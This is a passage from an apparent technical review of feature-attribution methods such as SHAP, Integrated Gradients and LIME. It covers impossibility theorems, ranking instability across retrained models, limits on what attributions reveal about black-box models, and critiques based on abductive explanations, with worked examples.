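The average of the two local scores is 1 for $f_0$ and 1.5 for $f_1$, while the global scores are 0.5 and 1. (The published proof gives $f_1$ a score of 1.5 in case A instead of 2, but the contradiction remains after correcting this.) The scores differ because MCI takes a maximum over subsets, and different subsets can give the largest gain in different cases. This proof assumes that MCI also applies to single cases. A longer version avoids that assumption by treating a single case as a population of one, and reaches the same contradiction. Shapley values don't have this problem because they are additive over games, so the score of an average game is the average of the scores.

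Consistency between model and data requires that if a model predicts the outcome perfectly, each feature has the same score for the model as for the data. Harel and colleagues combine this with two properties they attribute to SHAP. The first is that a feature scores zero if the model's output doesn't depend on it. The second is that if a subset of features has any value, at least one feature in it has a nonzero score.

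Suppose two identical features, $f_0$ and $f_1$, determine the outcome. One model uses only $f_0$, another uses only $f_1$, and both predict perfectly. The feature $f_1$ scores zero in the first model, and $f_0$ scores zero in the second. The scores for the data must match the scores for both models, so both features score zero for the data. But then no subset containing them can have any value, even though they determine the outcome.

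Whether SHAP has these properties depends on the removal method. With marginal removal, SHAP gives unused features zero, so the contradiction applies. With conditional removal, it gives both models the same scores, because they agree on every case that can occur, and each feature gets half the credit. Conditional SHAP is therefore consistent between model and data in this example.

In practice, the fitting method often determines which of the equivalent models an analyst gets. Harel and colleagues compare lasso regression, which can put the whole coefficient on one of two identical features, with ridge regression, which splits it equally. Under linear agreement, a coefficient of 1 would give scores of 1 and 0 with lasso but 0.25 and 0.25 with ridge, even though the two models make the same predictions.

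### Rankings that change with retraining

Even the same fitting method can produce different rankings, because many training procedures involve chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties of a ranking of features:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ a higher score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
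- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to a total.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two of the possible models order some pair of features differently. Suppose model $f$ scores $j$ higher and model $f'$ scores $k$ higher. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other. If it places $j$ first for $f$, then a stable ranking must also place $j$ first for $f'$, which is not faithful to $f'$. If it places $k$ first for $f$, it is not faithful to $f$.

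Caraker and colleagues summarise the result as a choice of any two of faithfulness, stability and completeness. By their definition, though, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. Faithfulness to $f$ requires $j$ above $k$, faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k$ above $j$, and a tie satisfies neither. Dropping completeness helps only if faithfulness means never reversing a model's order, so that a tie counts as faithful.

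The proof is short because it assumes that the models disagree. Caraker and colleagues justify this assumption with a symmetry argument. If exchanging two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then exchanging their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores swapped. Correlation alone isn't enough to make models disagree. In the running example, the coefficients of 2 and 1 will put $X_1$ first in nearly every model trained on a reasonable amount of data. In real data on 32,581 loans, Caraker and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.86 but no unstable pairs, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

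To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 gradient boosting models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if it had at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 whose order differed from the majority in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

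Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss unstable pairs. But false alarms are also possible, since by their own calculation a pair whose true rate is only 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. A dataset with 50 such pairs would have a 98% chance of being counted as unstable if the pairs were independent. One unstable pair near the bottom of a ranking is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, so the survey doesn't show that the most important features usually change.

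They can change, however. In data on breast tumours, tumour perimeter and area, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons. In simulated lending data with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of rejected applicants would get a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

### Averaging over models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues train several models with different seeds and average each feature's mean absolute SHAP value. In simulations with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the share of reversed pairs from 16–19% to 3–4%. If $\Delta$ is the average difference between two features' scores and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across models, keeping reversals below 5% takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, or roughly 120 for the two measures of tumour size.

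Averaging over seeds removes only the randomness of training. If two features are interchangeable, a finite sample will still make one look slightly more important, and the average will rank that one higher, though a new sample might reverse the order. It is therefore safer to resample the data as well, and to report a tie when the difference is small compared with its variation across resamples. The average also describes the training procedure rather than the deployed model, so a rejected applicant who wants to know why the model rejected them still needs that model's own attributions.

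*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) argues for combining models and explaining the result, rather than combining explanations of each model. It shows that errors in estimated LOCO and SAGE scores depend on how far the models fall short of the best possible predictions, and averaging predictions usually narrows that gap. The two approaches can give different scores. Suppose two features are identical, and half of the models are $3x_1$ and half are $3x_2$. Averaging the squared coefficients across models gives each feature 4.5, but the averaged model is $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$, whose squared coefficients are each 2.25.

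Caraker and colleagues also calculate how unequal the scores of two equally important features can become within one model. For gradient boosting, they predict a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. The formula assumes that a feature's score is proportional to the number of splits on it, and that whichever feature the first tree uses captures all the signal that the two share. A split into two halves captures much less of it. In their tests at this correlation, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth 3. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

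Caraker and colleagues state that the ratio for lasso is infinite at any positive correlation, because lasso keeps only one feature from each correlated group. This is true only if the penalty is large enough. In the running example, a small penalty reduces both coefficients slightly and keeps both features. They also checked their theorems by computer. The check confirms that the results follow from the assumptions, but not that real boosting algorithms meet those assumptions.

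They also misdescribe earlier research when they write that Bilodeau and colleagues prove that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The two properties are premises of that theorem, and marginal Shapley values have both.

### Different kinds of model

Rankings differ even more between different kinds of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. Their average accuracies were similar, from 79% for logistic regression to 83% for the best tree model. For the cases that all five models put in the same class, Thackshanaramana measured the rank correlation between each pair of models' SHAP attributions. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

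This can affect what people learn about decisions that concern them. For defendants whom both models rated as likely to reoffend, the main factor came out as prior convictions with one tree-based model and age with logistic regression.

Some of the gap may come from the study's use of one SHAP algorithm for trees and another for logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Predicting the same class is also a weak form of agreement, since one model may give that class a probability of 51% and the other 99%.

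In another test on identical training data, models of the same kind agreed perfectly, while tree-based and linear models had an average correlation of 0.37. The perfect agreement is weak evidence of stability because the boosting software uses every row and column by default, so changing the seed trains the same model again. Caraker and colleagues found instability with the same software because they used random subsets of rows and columns.

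Thackshanaramana also argues that the gap between trees and linear models persists with unlimited data if the true function has interactions, and disappears if the function is additive. But the gap can persist even when the function is additive. For $\mu(x) = x_1^2 + x_2$ with independent standard normal features, the best linear model is $1 + x_2$. Marginal Shapley gives $X_1$ an attribution of zero in the linear model but $x_1^2 - 1$ in a tree-based model that has learned the true function. Both attributions satisfy additive recovery because each correctly describes its own model.

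## What attributions that meet the axioms reveal about a black-box model

Axioms restrict the scores that a known model's features can receive. The user of a black-box model instead sees the scores and wants to learn about the model. For example, a rejected loan applicant may see the attribution for their savings and wonder whether saving more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions with completeness and additive recovery can be useless for such questions. Marginal Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough.

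### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a model has a single feature, spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a user wants to understand its prediction at $x = 6$. Model A is $f_A(x) = x$. Model B rises at first and then falls:

$$f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 4 + 0.6x & \text{if } x \le 5 \\ 12 - x & \text{if } x > 5. \end{cases}$$

Both models predict 6 at $x = 6$ and 5 on average. Under completeness, the only feature receives the whole difference, so its attribution is 1 in both models. But raising the feature from 6 to 7 raises model A's prediction and lowers model B's.

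| Model | Prediction at 6 | Average prediction | Attribution at 6 | Prediction at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| A, with a slope of 5 above $x = 7$ | 6 | 6.8 | −0.8 | 7 |

The last row shows the reverse problem. Making model A steeper above 7 doesn't change its predictions between 6 and 7, but it raises the average prediction and turns the attribution negative.

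Adding features doesn't help tell models A and B apart. If we add the same function of the other features to both models, additive recovery keeps the first feature's score at 1 in each, and the other features' scores also match.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses. Here, $H_0$ could contain the models whose prediction doesn't rise when the feature goes from 6 to 7, and $H_1$ the models whose prediction does. A test $h$ takes the attributions and returns the probability that the user chooses $H_1$. This probability is usually 0 or 1, but it can be in between if the user chooses at random.

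The quality of the test depends on how it performs on the least favourable model of each kind:

$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in H_0}\bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f, \mu, x))\bigr], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\Phi(f, \mu, x)).$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and picks $H_1$ with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no test based on complete attributions with additive recovery can do better:

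$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

The example contains the main idea of the proof. Models A and B have the same attributions, so any test returns the same probability $q$ for both. Since A belongs to $H_1$, the sensitivity is at most $q$. Since B belongs to $H_0$, the specificity is at most $1 - q$.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough for a function to behave in either way near $x$ and still vary freely further away. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces are enough, so neural networks easily satisfy this assumption. Second, the baseline must extend beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about. In the example, the user asks about values between 6 and 7, but the average prediction depends on values from 0 to 10, so the rest of model B can offset its different behaviour near 6.

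Besides the direction of a change, the theorem covers recourse (whether some feasible change would reverse a decision) and spurious features (whether the prediction depends at all on a feature such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray).

A test that is no better than guessing in the worst case can still be useful. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model uses a feature anywhere, and decides that it does whenever the marginal Shapley value isn't zero. The specificity of this test is 1, because a feature that the model ignores always scores zero. Its worst-case sensitivity is 0, because model A uses its feature but the feature's attribution is zero at $x = 5$. The sum is 1, the same as for always answering "no". Unlike a constant "no", however, a nonzero score proves that the model uses the feature.

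### When attributions do reveal local behaviour

The gradient satisfies additive recovery but not completeness, so the theorem doesn't cover it. At $x = 6$ the gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which correctly shows whether a very small increase in the feature raises or lowers the prediction. It can be wrong for larger increases. If model A turned downwards at 6.1 with a slope of −1, its gradient at 6 would still be 1, but raising the feature to 7 would lower the prediction to 5.2.

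Giving up completeness isn't enough, though. LIME with bins isn't complete either, but it uses only averages over bins, and a function that rises within a bin can have the same averages as one that falls.

A nearby baseline also helps. With a baseline of 7, the complete attribution at $x = 6$ is −1 for model A and 1 for model B, so the user learns how the prediction at 6 differs from the prediction at 7. With several features, the baseline should match the input in every feature except the one in question, because otherwise the attributions divide up the effect of changing several features at once. When only one feature differs, the attribution is the difference between two predictions, which the user could have obtained by querying the model directly.

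Another way out is to know something about the shape of the model. If it is linear, a marginal Shapley value divided by the feature's distance from its mean is the coefficient, which determines the effect of any change. A limit on curvature gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a model has one feature, the baseline is $r$, and the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size. Then

$$\left|\frac{f(x) - f(r)}{x - r} - f'(x)\right| \le \frac{M\,|x - r|}{2}.$$

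If the attribution is larger in size than $M(x - r)^2/2$, it therefore reveals the direction of the slope. At $x = 6$, an attribution of 6 with a baseline of 0 is large enough if $M$ is below $1/3$, and an attribution of 1 with a baseline of 5 is large enough if $M$ is below 2. But a user who knows nothing about the black box can't check this condition, because they don't know $M$.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) studies this dependence on the model class more generally. It calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. By this standard, gradients aren't informative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, since a slope at one point leaves the function almost unrestricted elsewhere. SHAP isn't informative about decision trees either. This standard is stricter than answering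 one question about a small change, so the gradient can fail it and still be right about model B.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes adding the missing structure to language models during training. It argues that explanations of an already trained model can succeed, but that ordinary training doesn't guarantee this because it optimises only for prediction. The argument doesn't establish how often attributions mislead users of language models in practice.

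### Typical models and repeated queries

Models A and B were chosen to defeat the test, so they don't show how well attributions do on more ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider performance averaged over polynomial models, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose the model is a polynomial in one feature, with independent standard normal coefficients, and the feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. At $x = 0.5$, the complete attribution has the same sign as the slope for all linear functions, about 70% of quadratics and 64% of polynomials of degree 10. At $x = 0$, the signs agree only half the time for any degree above 1. So attributions carry some information on average here, but often not enough to base a decision on, and the amount depends on the input the user asks about.

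Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions for models trained on eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing on concrete tasks, so the problem isn't confined to artificial functions.

Their alternative is to choose a specific question and then query the model repeatedly. To find out whether raising a feature from 6 to 7 would raise the prediction, a user needs only two predictions. Recourse, which means finding a change that would reverse a decision, takes more work because many changes may be possible. If 5% of the feasible changes would reverse the decision, trying 60 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If none of the 60 works, the user can conclude that successful changes are probably rare, but not that there are none.

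To rule them out, the user again needs to know something about the model. If the prediction can't change by more than 2 per unit of the feature, and the user checks it at intervals of 0.1, then every prediction in between is within 0.1 of the nearest checked value. With many features, checking every combination this way quickly becomes impossible.

Attribution methods also query the model, often thousands of times, but they combine its predictions in a way that doesn't depend on the user's question. For models A and B, the marginal Shapley value is based on an average that includes many predictions irrelevant to a change from 6 to 7 and gives hardly any weight to the prediction at 7.

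Direct queries require a question to ask and access to the model, which a rejected applicant usually doesn't have. Someone looking at a model for the first time may want a list of features worth investigating. Attributions can provide one, but the features on it still have to be investigated.

### Features that guarantee a prediction

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes a different criticism, about what it means for a feature to matter to a prediction. It defines this using abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

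Their first example has three binary features. The output is $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$, and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 0$. At $(1, 0, 1)$ the prediction is 0, and $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ together guarantee it. Feature 3 is therefore irrelevant, yet with all inputs equally likely its Shapley value is $1/8$. At $(1, 1, 1)$, feature 1 is relevant because it and feature 2 together guarantee the prediction, but its Shapley value is 0. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output by $1/4$ if only $x_2$ is known and lowers it by $1/4$ if only $x_3$ is known, so these contributions cancel.

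An irrelevant feature can even rank first. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four binary features, where the output is 1 only if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four are 0, the last three features guarantee a prediction of 0, whatever the value of $x_1$. But feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 that each of the others has.

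These numbers make sense as measures of how learning a feature's value changes the expected output. If $x_1$ were 1, the output could never be 1, so learning that $x_1 = 0$ doubles the expected output from $3/16$ to $3/8$. Feature 1 therefore gets a positive score, even though the other features guarantee an output of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject a defence based on the sign, because feature 1 neither helps to guarantee the 0 nor belongs to any minimal set of changes that would turn it into a 1. They are right that a reader who ranks features by absolute score to find what guaranteed the prediction will be misled, but that doesn't make the scores wrong as a way to divide the difference between the prediction and the average prediction among the features.

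They examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features, at all 16 inputs, to see how common such cases are. They emphasise the share of functions with at least one failure. The share of individual predictions with a failure, which can be calculated from their counts, is much lower for every type of failure except the first and mildest.

| Failure | Functions with at least one case | Individual predictions |
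|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The survey also gives every possible function equal weight, and most of these functions are mostly interactions. An additive function whose only outputs are 0 and 1 can depend on just one binary feature, since two separate effects would produce a third output value. So all the misrankings occur in models to which additive recovery doesn't apply. Fitted models are often much closer to additive, so these percentages can't be applied to them. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models with gradual outputs, where the test is which features keep the prediction similar rather than exactly the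 same.

One reply is to keep the Shapley formula and change the game. Suppose a subset of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, this is a unanimity game among the last three features, so each of them scores $1/3$ and feature 1 scores 0. In general, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) takes this approach and calls the results "corrected SHAP scores". *Shapley Revisited* (2025) also addresses the criticism and suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value.

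The simple version of the new game, however, does not satisfy additive recovery. To guarantee the exact output of $2x_1 + x_2$, one must fix both features, so each scores one half, whatever their nonzero coefficients. If the second coefficient were zero, the first feature would score 1. These scores show which features are needed to guarantee a prediction, but not how much each feature changes it.

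Huang and Marques-Silva point out that for one class of Boolean circuits, exact SHAP scores take only polynomial time to compute, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can produce scores for these circuits that are zero exactly for the irrelevant features.

The same paper found that the SHAP software approximates exact Shapley values poorly. On six public datasets with binary features, the software put all features in the correct order for only 113 of 3,200 predictions. This problem is separate from the one about relevance, and arguably more worrying for users who accept the definition of the Shapley value.

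### What axioms are good for

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, conclude that the field should no longer start from axioms. They consider completeness and the requirement that unused features score zero too restrictive. Together with linearity and a given baseline, these two axioms determine the attributions of every additive model.

For other smooth models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that any method with these properties gives attributions equal to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the attributions depend on the model in a sufficiently stable way, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's maximum curvature. They take this as a sign that all such methods behave alike and may share the known weaknesses of multiplying gradients by inputs, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images.

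This is convincing for nearly linear models, but the bound allows large differences for others. In the earlier example of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ with a baseline of 0, multiplying the gradient by the input gives 540 and 108, three times the scores from Integrated Gradients.

Their alternative keeps only linearity and builds attributions from simple functions. With two features between 0 and 1, the simplest is an indicator function, which is 1 inside a rectangle $a < x_1 \le b$, $c < x_2 \le d$ and 0 outside it. They give feature 1 a score of $d - c$ if $x_1$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and zero otherwise. The idea is that if the rectangle covers almost the whole range of $x_2$, the condition on $x_2$ is nearly always met, so the condition on $x_1$ deserves most of the credit. Feature 2 gets $b - a$ by the same rule.

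To explain another model, one cuts the square into many small rectangles, treats the model as constant on each, and adds up the attributions. As the rectangles shrink, the score of feature 1 approaches

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy.$$

This is the partial dependence curve for uniformly distributed features, before centring. For $2x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, it gives scores of 2.5 and 2. For a model that is just $x_1$, it gives the unused second feature a score of 0.5, because the curve includes the average prediction.

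A different building block removes this defect. If we subtract the rectangle's area from each score, the scores for $2x_1 + x_2$ become 1 and 0.5. These satisfy additive recovery and add up to the prediction (3) minus the average (1.5). The unused feature then scores zero. Taimeskhanov and Garreau present the freedom to choose building blocks as an advantage, and several existing methods fit their framework. But someone still has to choose, and the obvious reason to prefer the second version is that it satisfies the axioms.

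The construction also doesn't avoid the problem with models A and B. With only one feature, the first version returns the prediction, which is 6 for both models.

Sarpong and Commey defend axioms as a way to find out why methods disagree. In their view, asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Their own example suggests that axioms explain only some disagreements. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, but gives them 0 and 1 with a baseline of $(1, 0)$. The method and its axioms are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the baseline among the choices that a study should report, along with the meaning of a missing feature.

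Like Caraker and colleagues, they misdescribe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. They say it shows that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes four more axioms, about the stability of attributions under small changes to the input, redundant features, model updates and shifts in the data. The axiom about model updates addresses a real weakness, since attributions of heart-signal classifiers trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52 in *Signal or noise?*. But stability alone is easy to achieve, because a rule that assigns zero to every feature is perfectly stable.

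Stability can also conflict with the user's task. Suppose a model accepts applicants whose feature value is above 1 or below −1. The smallest change that gets an applicant at 0.1 accepted is an increase, while for an applicant at −0.1 it is a decrease. If the sign of the attribution is meant to show this direction and the attribution must change continuously, it must be zero for some value between −0.1 and 0.1, and an applicant with that value gets no direction.

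*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises popular methods for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model cancel noise. Earache is a suppressor variable in the earlier example with smoking and gum chewing. If a model predicts the outcome by subtracting earache from gum chewing, additive recovery and completeness require a nonzero attribution for earache whenever it differs from its average. That attribution would mislead a scientist looking for quantities related to cancer, but a score of zero would hide the model's use of earache from someone deciding which features it needs.
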